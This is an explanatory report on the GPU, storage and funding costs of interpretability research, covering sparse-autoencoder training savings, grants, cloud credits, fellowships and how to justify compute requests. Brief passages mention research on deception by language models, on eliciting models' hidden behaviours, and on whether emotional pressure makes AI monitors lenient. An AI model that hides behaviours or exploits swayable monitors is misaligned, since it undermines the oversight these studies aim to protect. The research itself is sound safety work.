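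The suite's figure leaves out the same things. If a laboratory needed three or four times the planned runs, as in the transcoder study, the suite would take 140,000 to 190,000 GPU-hours, or 9% to 12% of the computing for the model. Storing activations could cost more than the GPUs, since the $2.2 million a month calculated earlier for storing Gemma Scope 2's data is almost nine times the $250,000 for training the one suite.

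## Reducing the compute a study needs

Dictionary training took about three-quarters of the GPU-hours in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder study, so the largest savings usually come from training fewer dictionaries or using less compute to train them. CLT-Forge, for example, reduces the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders. For other kinds of study, attribution patching replaces thousands of exact patches with three passes per pair of prompts, and NDIF runs large models for outside researchers.

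### Borrowing a dictionary

Using a released dictionary requires only a download, so it makes sense to look for one first. This saves the most compute for big models. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* offers one for a 70-billion-parameter model. Running a billion tokens through all the layers of a model that size takes about 97 GPU-hours before dictionary training starts.

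The dictionary has to come from the same model, layer and position in the layer. It may still fit badly if someone has trained the model further. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In five of the six layers tested, SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well in the chat-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, and they did worse only in the deepest layer. Ordinary language models may behave differently.

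A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well on average but lack a feature the study needs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) notes that SAEs trained on general text often miss refusal in chat models. A dictionary trained on the chat-tuned model is a safer choice for studying refusals. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* provides such dictionaries for three Qwen3 models, but covers only some layers of the largest.

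Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to make it smaller, does less damage than one might expect. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's released SAEs to pruned Gemma models. In Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance the SAE failed to explain rose from 1.1% to 2.4% after a method called Wanda removed half the weights, and to 7.7% with the simpler method of removing the smallest weights.

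SAEs can also work less well on text unlike their training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* found that SAEs trained only on medical text reconstructed medical activations better than general ones did. However, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that, in GPT-2 small, SAEs trained on the kind of text being studied had higher precision but lower recall than general ones.

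If only the text is different, researchers can keep the old SAE and train a small second one on its reconstruction errors. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) did this for chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates, and results on general text changed by less than 1%.

A reasonable test is to run about a million tokens of the study's own text through the model and compare the dictionary's error on that text with its error on general text. If the two errors are close, and some feature responds to labelled examples of the concept, the dictionary is good enough to use. If the error is much higher only on specialised text, a second SAE may be enough. If it is also higher on general text, the model has probably changed too much. The test takes under half an hour for all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model.

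Stored activations can also be reused, but only for the same model, layer and text. Goodfire needed about 33 TB to store compressed activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large model. Moving that data to another cloud provider would cost about $3,000 at the rate assumed earlier.

### Using fewer activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can train on the same stored activations several times. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) measured how many distinct activations an SAE needs before adding more stops helping. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, varying the dictionary size, the length of training and the number of distinct activations. For SAEs trained on 1.28 billion activations, including repeats, the table shows the smallest number of distinct activations that came within half a percentage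 point of the best explained variance.

| Features | Distinct activations | Times each is used | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 20 million | 64 | 0.16 TB |
| 32,768 | 40 million | 32 | 0.33 TB |
| 65,536 | 80 million | 16 | 0.66 TB |
| 131,072 | 160 million | 8 | 1.3 TB |

Without repetition, every row would need 10.5 TB. A dictionary needs roughly 1,200 distinct activations per feature, but the number depends on the text and on how much loss is acceptable. A dictionary of 32,768 features needed twice as many activations when they came from mathematical text. In a shorter series of runs, halving the tolerance for loss doubled the number needed for three of the four dictionary sizes.

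Koriagin and colleagues describe the value of repetition with a formula. If *U* distinct activations are each repeated *R* times after their first use, they are worth about as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

fresh ones. In the simpler of two fits, *R*\* is 13.7. Twenty million activations used 64 times are then worth about 290 million fresh ones, and further repetition can never make them worth more than 294 million. A second version, in which *R*\* falls by about 31% each time the dictionary doubles in size, fits the results better. Larger dictionaries therefore benefit less from repetition.

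A dictionary can't learn a feature that is absent from its training sample, however many times the sample is repeated. If a feature is active once in 10 million tokens, and tokens are treated as independent, a sample of 20 million has a 14% chance of missing it. The omission would hardly change the average explained variance, so the researcher probably wouldn't notice. For a study of rare dangerous behaviour, it makes sense to supplement the sample with texts that show the behaviour.

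Reusing activations reduces computation less than storage, because the SAE still trains on all 1.28 billion activations. For one dictionary of 131,072 features halfway through an 8-billion-parameter model, using each activation eight times roughly halves the total computation. If six dictionaries already share the same activations, reuse saves only about 15%. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times, and their main results come from single runs.

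They also didn't test whether the same features return with less data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction with 25 million activations was close to that with 500 million, and with 5 million it was only slightly worse. But in one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, closely matched a feature learned from 500 million.

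Some of the mismatch may not be due to the amount of data, since even two full runs share only some of their features. Still, the rise from 2% to 29% is a good reason to use more data when a study's conclusion depends on particular features. Tens of millions of activations may be enough for a study that needs only reconstruction or simple classification.

### Switch SAEs

In an ordinary SAE, every activation is compared with every feature. A Switch SAE divides the features among several small SAEs, called experts, and a router sends each activation to only one of them. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, give the training computation per activation as

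$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \frac{2Md}{N}$$

where *M* is the total number of features, *d* the length of the activation and *N* the number of experts. Eight experts therefore cut the computation to an eighth for the same number of features. The training loss includes a penalty for sending too many activations to the same expert.

On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as ordinary SAEs with about a tenth of the computation. However, they needed more features to do so, partly because two experts may each have to learn the same feature. Between 5% and 10% of their features had a near duplicate, compared with almost none in an ordinary SAE. More features also require more labelling, which can cost more than training.

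With the same number of features, how much quality drops depends on where the activations come from. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the variance explained fell only from 96.1% to 95.5%. On the output of an early MLP in GPT-2, the recovered share of the model's performance fell from 89% to 70%. Mudide and colleagues didn't test steering or circuit tracing. Duplicate features could cause problems in those uses, because researchers might set one copy to zero and leave the other active.

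One developer used a Switch SAE with 32 experts to train a dictionary of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small in 26 minutes, on a cloud machine with 16 GB of GPU memory. That time excludes generating the 300 million stored activations used for training, which would take an H100 only about three minutes at the speed assumed earlier. Generating activations for the same number of tokens would take 3.3 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model. The developer reported that training was about 10 times as fast as with an ordinary SAE, while the formula gives 32 times, so it would be risky to budget for the full theoretical saving.

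### Lower precision

Researchers can also store the numbers used in training in fewer bytes. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* tests eleven ways to do this on two small models. For an autoencoder with 262,144 features, storing each weight in 2 bytes and the optimizer's two running averages for that weight in 1 byte each reduced memory use from 50 to 22 GiB and made each training step 1.4 times as fast.

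Goodfire then fitted 1,048,576 features on a single H100, together with Gemma 2 2B, by using low precision and recomputing some intermediate values instead of storing them. In smaller tests, recomputation made each step 31–39% slower. Recomputation alone reached 524,288 features, so adding low precision doubled the number. Goodfire ran only 200 training steps at the full size and didn't measure the quality of the result. At the speed it reports, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours.

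Low precision made no measurable difference on a standard set of 113 classification tasks, but it caused errors on rare, very large activations. At the first token of a text, which Goodfire had left out of training, the reconstruction error was 23 times as large as with full precision. Most of this error came from rounding in the running averages. If each small change rounds to zero, the average never moves. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, so small changes add up correctly over many steps. It reduced the factor from 23 to 2.1 and made each step less than 2% slower.

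Goodfire recommends 1-byte averages with stochastic rounding. Where memory allows, 2-byte averages may be better. Their error was only 1.2 times the full-precision figure in a single run, and they took just 9 GiB more memory for a million features. In SAEs that learn a threshold for each feature, the averages for the thresholds should stay at full precision, because with 1-byte averages 70 features were active per token instead of 17.

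### Trying one layer first

A pilot shows whether a study is worth running at full size. The first run can use a small model, just to find mistakes in the code. In *Aligned Training* (2026), training an SAE on 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on one H100, for models of 160 million and 2 billion parameters. The next run should use one layer of the study's target model, because a small model may not show the behaviour.

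Evaluation can take more computation than training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 3 hours on an H100 to train one SAE on 300 million tokens, but 500–650 hours to evaluate 16 SAEs, because the researchers tested each one at many points during training. A pilot study usually needs to test each SAE only once, at the end of training.

Researchers should write down a stopping rule before they see any results. For a study of what causes a behaviour, it could be:

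- Continue with a layer only if setting the chosen features to zero changes the behaviour at least twice as much as setting equally active random features to zero, on prompts not used to choose them.
- Stop if the model's own neurons do as well.
- Stop enlarging the dictionary or its training data when the improvement is smaller than the difference between two runs with different seeds.

The factor of two is a matter of judgement, but fixing it in advance prevents researchers from lowering it after a disappointing result. The last condition prevents them from starting a larger run because of a difference that may be noise. In Goodfire's tests, two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084 in AUC, so a gain of 0.005 wouldn't justify a larger run. The full study should require features to recur in a second run, but a small pilot shouldn't, since Ghosh and colleagues found so few close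 matches with little data.

Explained variance alone is a poor basis for deciding when to stop training an SAE. In some models, a few huge activations make nearly all the variance lie along one direction, which an SAE can easily reproduce. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The problem also affects which features look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage didn't recur in another run.

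Leaving out the first token of each text solves most of this problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3%. It doesn't help in Qwen-2.5-7B, where researchers can instead remove the direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, removing the direction and adding it back increased the share of the top 50 features that recurred, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

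### Cutting down a full plan

Suppose researchers want to know what determines when a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical text refuses a question. They plan to train 192 SAEs on the model's residual stream, one for each combination of 32 layers, three sparsity settings and two seeds. Each SAE has 131,072 features, and training uses 1.28 billion tokens. Six SAEs fit on an H200 alongside the model, so the researchers train the six for one layer together, then move to the next layer.

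They first test the released Llama Scope dictionaries and find that they fit the first 28 layers but not the last four. For those four, they store 160 million activations per layer and use each activation eight times. They then switch to SAEs with eight experts, which should be about 2.7 times as fast if they get a third of the theoretical gain, as in the 26-minute example. Lower precision saves no more time here, because the assumed GPU speed is already the speed for 2-byte numbers, but it lets several dictionaries share a cheaper H100.

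A pilot before full-size training covers the four layers with 16,384 features and a tenth of the training, and takes about 2 GPU-hours. Two layers pass the stopping rule, and one sparsity setting is clearly good enough. The prices use Nebius's October rates and include a month of storage where the plan needs it.

| Plan after each step | Dictionaries | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 192 | 1,330 | $7,200 |
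| Borrow dictionaries for 28 layers | 24 | 192 | $1,040 |
| Repeat stored activations | 24 | 139 | $860 |
| Switch SAEs, on an H100 | 24 | 53 | $345 |
| Pilot, then two layers at one setting | 4 | 12 | $110 |

Borrowing and the pilot account for most of the saving. With only those two steps, and ordinary SAEs trained on fresh activations, the study would take about 40 GPU-hours and cost $220. Repeating activations and using Switch SAEs would save another $110. In a study this small, that hardly justifies the extra programming and the risk of duplicate features. Both techniques become worthwhile when the borrowed dictionaries don't fit and researchers have to train all 192.

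## Who pays for the compute

The cheapest version of the Llama-3.1-8B plan costs about $110, which many researchers could pay with their own money. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder study would have cost about $5,000 at October's rental prices, and a laboratory-sized suite of dictionaries about $250,000. For larger work, researchers outside companies use cash grants, cloud credits and computing allocations. A cash grant can cover GPUs, salaries or anything else in the agreed budget. A cloud credit is a prepaid balance with one cloud company, and an allocation is a set amount of time on a public or university computer.

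By late November 2026, most of the large calls for proposals had closed. The main options for someone who needed compute soon were small grants from a new fund, cloud companies' credit schemes, and starter allocations on US public machines.

### Cash grants

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, ran a call for proposals in 2026 solely for interpretability research. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project over one to three years, and applicants could request either money for compute or time on its own machines. Individuals, universities, national laboratories and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. Schmidt Sciences capped indirect costs, which cover things like buildings and administration, at 10%, much less than many US universities normally charge.

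Schmidt Sciences' call for proposals covered only deception by language models. Researchers had to propose ways to detect or reduce it, and the funder wanted tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's weights. A project on a better training objective for sparse autoencoders would qualify only if it also tested whether the result helped with monitoring or steering. The funder also welcomed negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently works better than steering based on interpretability. Applications closed on 26 May, and a larger investment may follow if this pilot goes well.

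Schmidt Sciences offered more money in a related, broader call on trustworthy AI, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more. It also offered credits for commercial models and help from software engineers. The call closed on 17 May.

Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, last ran a big call for technical safety proposals in 2025, which closed in April. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, according to its *Request for Proposals*. Researchers could apply for cloud computing and model access without requesting salaries, and the first step was a 300-word summary. The funder was especially interested in using interpretability for realistic tasks, and it also wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship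 there that includes processing incoming proposals and helping to write a future call, so it may be worth getting in touch before one opens.

Many researchers used to get small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, but its managers are stepping down and closing it. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000. EA Funds, which hosted it, has launched the Transformative AI Fund with a new team. Individuals and organizations can apply at any time, typically for less than $150,000. The new fund started with only about $1 million and was trying to raise more. EA Funds hasn't promised a response time and says replies will be slower at first.

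The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project with other governments, charities and AI companies. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, with additional cloud and model credits available. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization and project partner, put the cloud credits from AWS at up to £5 million for the whole round. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won funding, or fewer than one in 13.

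UK AISI said in February 2026 that the next round would open in the summer, but it now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants. Its smaller Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and may no longer be taking proposals. UK AISI's *Grants* gives a range of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits in the UK and abroad, with compute available case by case. AISI normally pays a month in arrears, after the recipient reports on milestones. Unlike a university, a small nonprofit may struggle to cover a large GPU bill while it waits.

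The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, offers grants, compute and office space through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which has hubs in San Francisco and Berlin and a new one in Cape Town. The application deadline was 31 October 2026.

### Cloud credits

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) offers Stanford researchers up to $100,000 in computing credits, donated by Google, through its *Google Cloud Credit Grants*. Applicants write one paragraph for requests of $5,000 or less and up to two pages for requests above $20,000. HAI gives priority to small and medium requests. Students need a faculty member's endorsement. The credits expire one year after they reach the researcher's account, with no extensions. The 2026 call closed on 16 September.

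The cloud companies also run their own schemes. Granted's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* (2026) describes their terms as of February. Granted sells grant-writing software and isn't connected with the schemes, so applicants should confirm the amounts with each provider:

- AWS has no fixed limit for faculty and staff and gives students up to $5,000. Its credits expire after a year.
- Google gives faculty, postdoctoral researchers and researchers at nonprofit laboratories up to $5,000, and doctoral students $1,000.
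- Microsoft offers Azure credits for early trials, for moving existing work to its cloud and for building tools.

All three accept applications throughout the year. Researchers can spend a credit only with the provider that issued it, so the amount of compute it buys depends on that provider's prices. At AWS's on-demand price of $7.91 an hour per H200 GPU, a student's $5,000 credit would pay for 632 GPU-hours. It would pay for about 1,600 on interruptible machines, if the credit's terms allow them and the student can keep all eight GPUs in a server busy.

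Nvidia's academic programme is much larger. According to Granted, it gives up to 30,000 H100 hours, which would cost $135,000 at Nebius's October rate. Researchers can instead receive up to eight workstation GPUs or two small desktop machines. However, Granted lists the qualifying subjects as robotics, autonomous vehicles, mobile networks and federated learning, so an interpretability project may not be eligible.

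### Public and university machines

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs two programmes that pool other institutions' computers. The simpler one, ACCESS, offers researchers based in the US free computing time on dozens of systems. According to Granted, its smallest awards, called Explore, require a one-page abstract and take days to approve. Applicants don't need to lead a laboratory or have an NSF grant, so Explore is a good way to get computing time for a pilot study. The largest awards have two application periods a year, which in 2026 closed at the end of January and on 31 July.

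The other programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads with 13 federal agencies and 28 companies and other partners. It offers cloud credits, datasets and trained models as well as supercomputer time. US universities, nonprofits and some start-ups can apply, as can graduate students with a letter from their adviser. Its pilot has supported over 400 research teams. NSF is now choosing an organization to run NAIRR permanently, for up to $35 million over five years, so the terms may change. Researchers who only need to run a large open model can also use NDIF, the free service for recording and changing activations.

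The US Department of Energy has far bigger machines, and researchers outside the US can use them too. A typical award in its main programme, INCITE, is 500,000 to 1 million node-hours on the Frontier or Aurora supercomputer, and each node contains several GPUs. Even 500,000 node-hours is more than ten times what the laboratory suite needs. Smaller projects could request time on Perlmutter, which has over 7,000 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. Granted says applications normally close in early October. It expected another call, for risky research that fits the department's mission, to open in November 2026.

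The UK equivalent is the AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. EuroHPC, a partnership between the European Union and participating countries, shares out time on machines such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Frontier and LUMI have AMD GPUs, so researchers may have to rewrite code that relies on Nvidia's software.

Some universities also have their own large computing clusters. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, lends faculty across the university up to 64 GPUs for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours (Lang, 2026, *Kempner Institute Announces 2026 Accelerator Awards Request for Proposals*). Applications opened on 14 April, and the institute explicitly welcomes rigorous studies of how AI systems work.

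### How the three kinds differ

| | Cash grant | Cloud credit | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for | Compute, storage, model access and salaries, within the budget | One company's services | Time on particular machines, often with storage |
| Time limit | One to three years at Schmidt Sciences | One year at AWS and Stanford | 30 days at the Kempner Institute |
| Choice of hardware | Anything for rent | Whatever the company has available | Whatever the machine contains |
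| Effect of doubled GPU prices | Half as many GPU-hours | Half as many GPU-hours | None |
| Smallest application | 300 words for the 2025 Open Philanthropy call | One paragraph at Stanford | One page for ACCESS |

Cash is the most flexible form of funding, but the amount of compute it buys depends on market prices. At Nebius's list prices, $100,000 bought about 28,600 H200-hours in October 2025 and 18,500 a year later. When prices rise, researchers with cash can rent H100s instead or move to another company, while those with credits can only choose among one company's machines. Price changes don't affect awards made in GPU-hours.

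Allocations suit planned work better than exploratory work. The Kempner Institute's largest award almost exactly matches the estimated 47,000 GPU-hours for the laboratory suite, which consists of many similar runs that researchers can schedule in advance. A researcher doing exploratory work, who needs to study each result before choosing the next experiment, would leave most of the 64 GPUs idle and couldn't save the unused hours for later.

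### Fellowships with a compute budget

Researchers without a university post can get compute through a fellowship. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week for four months and provides about $15,000 a month for compute and other research expenses. This research budget comes to about $60,000 over the four months, enough for some 11,000 H200-hours at Nebius's price. Fellows need permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada, and they mainly use open models and publicly available services rather than Anthropic's own systems. Hanna and Piotrowski began the open-source circuit-tracing work in this programme.

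Rumage (2026) reported in June, in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, that Anthropic was taking rolling applications for a group of fellows starting in late September or October. The fellowship now covers five areas, including safety, security and economics.

MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, places fellows with mentors from companies and research groups. For its 12-week winter 2027 programme, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month to live on, plus housing and meals. Fellows on technical projects also get up to $16,000 a month for compute, and others get up to $8,000. Over three months, a technical fellow could receive up to $48,000 for compute and other fellows up to $24,000. The programme's website gives only the $24,000 figure.

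MATS has raised these budgets quickly. In summer 2026, it gave each fellow $12,000 for 12 weeks, so the most a technical fellow can receive has quadrupled in two rounds. Higher GPU prices probably explain part of the increase, but Nebius's H200 price rose only 54% over the year.

### How far universities are behind companies

Lang calls the Kempner cluster one of the world's largest academic AI clusters. She says its awards provide computing at a scale that Harvard's faculty can't otherwise get and that is usually too expensive to rent. Renting the same 46,080 hours on H100s would cost about $207,000 at Nebius's October rate.

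By the earlier estimate, Google would have needed about 35 times as many GPU-hours to train Gemma 3 27B. Harvard is unusually rich, so most universities are probably further behind than this comparison suggests. Companies also do interpretability research on a scale few universities could match. At the storage price assumed earlier, storing the data behind Gemma Scope 2 for one month would cost twice as much as the largest interpretability grant from Schmidt Sciences.

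But university researchers can use most of the methods described so far without a company's budget. The transcoder study would take about 2% of the largest Kempner award, and probes or attribution graphs need much less. The gap between university and company budgets matters most for training dictionaries on every layer of a large model and for working with trillion-parameter models.

More GPUs also wouldn't give outsiders the weights of closed models, which they would need for experiments like Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

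### Money from AI companies

AI companies provide much of this support. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS are also partners. Google's gift pays for Stanford's credits. This funding creates a conflict of interest, because interpretability researchers may discover that a company's model is less safe than the company claims. Researchers hoping for another grant might avoid looking for such a result or describe it more gently, even if the company never interferes.

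Funding can also influence which questions researchers study. Anthropic's fellows work on projects in line with the company's research priorities, and its staff mentor them. Anthropic says that more than 40% of fellows in earlier groups received a full-time job offer from the company. Cloud credits may influence researchers' methods, since Stanford HAI prefers proposals that make distinctive use of Google Cloud.

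Companies that fund interpretability research often don't choose who gets the money. Stanford HAI makes its own awards, and AISI had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. Anthropic expects its fellows to produce something public, usually a paper. Other researchers can repeat work done on open models, such as the Google and Alibaba models that the circuit-tracer library supports. Some research depends on a company's cooperation because nobody else can examine the internals of its closed models.

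These safeguards make it harder for a company to suppress a result or favour a friendly applicant. They do less to limit its influence over which questions researchers study, and a review panel can't remove the pressure on a researcher who wants a job at the company. When an important claim concerns a company's own model, it would be safer if someone with no funding or job offer from that company repeated the work.

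Philanthropic money may not be fully independent either, because donors who own shares in AI companies may share some of the companies' interests. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned giving, with much of the early spending going towards making the arrival of advanced AI go well.

Governments are the main alternative, though they also have their own priorities. In June 2026, NSF and the US defence research agency DARPA announced AI Forge, which plans to fund university projects on interpretability, control and robustness at roughly $750,000 to $3 million for a year. Only US universities and military academies could respond to the first request for information, which closed on 22 June. Meanwhile, Granted reported that NSF's computing directorate had made 474 grants so far in 2026, compared with an average of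 838.

### Whether people are scarcer than GPUs

MATS, EA Funds and Granted each work on the shortage they describe. Granted calls compute the bottleneck for most AI research, and it helps people apply for funding. MATS describes reducing the risks from powerful AI as one of the most "talent-constrained" challenges in the world, and it trains researchers. EA Funds thinks that the field has many training programmes but too few organizations to employ the people they train, and that founders are hard to find. It wants to pay for new organizations.

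The costs of studies mostly support the view that people are scarcer than compute. All the GPU time in the transcoder study would cost less than a week and a half of one Anthropic fellow's stipend. Researchers' time, rather than computing, also limited the search for the circuit in GPT-2 small. Adding another good researcher would help work like this much more than doubling the GPU budget.

The fellowship programmes set aside a lot of money for compute. MATS allows technical fellows up to two and a half times as much for compute as for living expenses, and Anthropic provides almost equal amounts for the two. These figures are limits, so they don't show how much fellows actually spend on compute. Anthropic's budget also covers other research expenses, and a fellow who spends it on commercial models may hardly use a GPU.

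AISI turned down more than 700 proposals for the Alignment Project. This could mean that good researchers lack money or that many of the proposals were weak, but AISI hasn't published enough about them to tell.

The compute a project needs depends on the model. Someone studying an 8-billion-parameter model with released dictionaries can do a great deal with one GPU, and is more likely to run out of time than compute. A group studying a trillion-parameter model needs at least eight of the largest GPUs to record a single activation, however many skilled people it has. Argonne National Laboratory's APEX programme gives each project time on Aurora, help from the laboratory's staff and a postdoctoral researcher whose salary the laboratory pays. The last call closed in February 2026.

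## Requesting compute and spending an award

Reviewers have to decide whether the compute an applicant requests fits the work, usually without seeing the code. They can check the total only if the applicant shows which runs it covers and how long each one takes.

### A request that a reviewer can recalculate

Take the study of refusals in a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier plan assumed that released dictionaries fit 28 of the model's 32 layers, but suppose they fit none. The researchers would then have to train all 192 dictionaries themselves, six per layer. By the usual formula, the six for a middle layer should take about 42 GPU-hours, and a pilot with 1% of the training data should take 25 minutes. If the pilot takes 30 minutes, a full layer will take about 50 GPU-hours, and the request should use that figure.

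| Part of the request | What the researchers write |
|---|---|
| Question | Which features determine when the medical model refuses? |
| Model | The medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the refusals occur |
| Runs | 32 layers × 3 sparsity settings × 2 seeds = 192 dictionaries |
| Pilot | Six dictionaries on one layer with 1% of the data: 30 minutes on one H200 |
| GPU-hours | 32 layers × 50 hours = 1,600 |
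| Buffer | 25% for failed runs = 400 |
| Price | 2,000 hours × $5.40 = $10,800 |
| Storage | 192 dictionaries × 4.3 GB = 0.8 TB, with no stored activations |
| Release | Dictionaries, code, prompts and all results, including negative ones |
| With half the money | Every second layer: 1,000 GPU-hours, $5,400 |

Researchers should plan a half-budget version of their project before anyone asks for it, because the obvious cut may be a bad one. Dropping one of the two seeds would save only about 41%, since the model still has to run for every layer, and would leave no way to check that features recur across seeds. Studying every second layer would save half and keep both seeds, although it could miss the layer that matters most.

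A 25% buffer is in line with *Generalized Resource Estimation*, the US NAIRR Pilot's guide for applicants, which suggests 20–30% early in a project. This covers crashes and debugging but not new ideas. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder study used three to four times the hours of its main grid, so researchers who expect to try variants should list them as separate runs. Those with records from an earlier project can instead base the buffer on that project's ratio of actual to planned hours.

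### Two applications on Manifund

Manifund is a website where people publicly post funding applications. It also gives selected AI safety experts budgets of at least $100,000, from which they can quickly make grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

A doctoral student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, applied on Manifund for $83,332 to fund five projects led by people the student mentors. None of the money is for salaries, because the researchers already have funding for their time. The last column below shows what the GPU-hours would cost at Nebius's October rates, assuming H100s for the project on teaching skills, for which no GPU is specified.

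| Project | Budget | GPU-hours | GPU cost at Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether fine-tuning teaches a skill or brings out an existing one | $16,000 | 4,050 | $18,200 |
| Finding hidden behaviour by asking for stories | $22,200 | 4,000 | $18,000 |
| The geometry of a model's personas | $8,298 | 1,250 | $5,600 |
| How models represent the user | $9,445 | 1,440 | $7,800 |
| Whether distress makes AI monitors lenient | $13,500 | None | – |
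| Contingency of 20% | $13,889 | – | – |

The mentor explains clearly what each project will test and why a negative result would still be useful. For example, it would be good news if AI monitors turned out to resist emotional pressure. In preliminary tests on six sets of models, the project on stories found hidden behaviours that direct questions missed. The mentor promises to report how the contingency was spent, and either to return any unspent money or to agree on another use for it with the funder.

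A reviewer would still ask what price per GPU-hour the budgets assume. At Nebius's rate, the GPUs for the project on teaching skills would cost more than its whole budget, which also has to cover storage and conference travel for two people. At November's market price of $2.95 per H100-hour, the GPUs would cost about $11,900, leaving $4,100 for storage and travel. The mentor gave the funder detailed calculations and offers them to other donors on request, but other readers can't check them.

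The number of runs also needs explaining. That project combines four model sizes, three fine-tuning methods, five seeds and 19 amounts of data. Testing every combination would take at least 1,140 runs, which leaves at most 3.6 GPU-hours for each, including the analysis and the training of the original models. The largest model has about 180 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the average is a poor estimate of the hours either one needs. A pilot that measured the hours for each size would show whether the total is enough.

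The contingency is hard to judge because most of the projects have their own buffers, and the mentor may spend the shared money on projects outside the five. The mentor doesn't say which projects should go ahead if only $40,000 arrives. A comment on the application begins "Approved!" and praises the projects but gives no amount, so it doesn't show that anyone paid the full sum.

Sonu Babu, a postgraduate computer science student, asks for $36,500 to spend 11 months learning interpretability and turning the work into free tutorials. The budget is $22,000 for living costs, $8,000 for a computer, $6,000 for cloud GPUs and $500 for other expenses. Babu describes each stage of the work and, unlike the mentor, specifies an option for partial funding, a six-month version for $19,000.

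The $6,000 for GPUs is the least explained part. Babu wants it for "large-scale experiments" in months 8 to 10 but doesn't name a model or give the number of runs. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists an A100 at $2.40 an hour, so the money would buy 2,500 hours, more than one GPU could use running nonstop for three months. Patching every attention head of an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 short pairs of prompts would take an A100 perhaps an hour and a half.

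The six-month version leaves out the large experiments but still relies on the cloud budget. Six months of living costs at $2,000 a month, the full $6,000 for GPUs and the $500 add up to $18,500, so Babu seems to have kept nearly all the compute after cutting the work that needed it. In April 2026, the application showed no sign that anyone had funded it.

### Technical justifications for public machines

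The NAIRR pilot, which lists interpretability among its priorities, requires much more detail about computing than either Manifund application contains. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) explains that a full request has at most three pages. Roughly one page covers the research goal, and another covers compute and storage. The rest covers the team's experience with similar work and the support it needs.

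At least two reviewers read each request, in rounds held about once a month. They consider whether the project fits the programme's priorities, whether it needs these machines, whether the team can start at once and whether the requested amounts make sense. A committee with members from every computing provider then assigns successful projects to machines and may change the amount or machine requested. Applicants hear within three months, and getting access takes another one to three weeks.

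Michael and Middelkoop give an example of a weak justification. The applicants request 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The earlier experiments they cite total only 5,000 to 5,600 GPU-hours. They also want 40 TB of storage for about 10 TB of data. They may have planned many repeats, but they don't say how many.

Their examples of excellent requests aren't perfect either. One team plans 200 training runs and reports that a similar run took 500 hours on an A100 and that H100s are about twice as fast. It requests 50,000 GPU-hours and another 25,000 hours on a different kind of chip. The GPU figure is right if half the runs use A100s or if all 200 use H100s, but in the second case the other 25,000 hours are unexplained. Another team wants 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $1,375 a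 month, but the team wrote $1,335. A reviewer can find and correct this mistake in seconds because the team shows every number behind the total.

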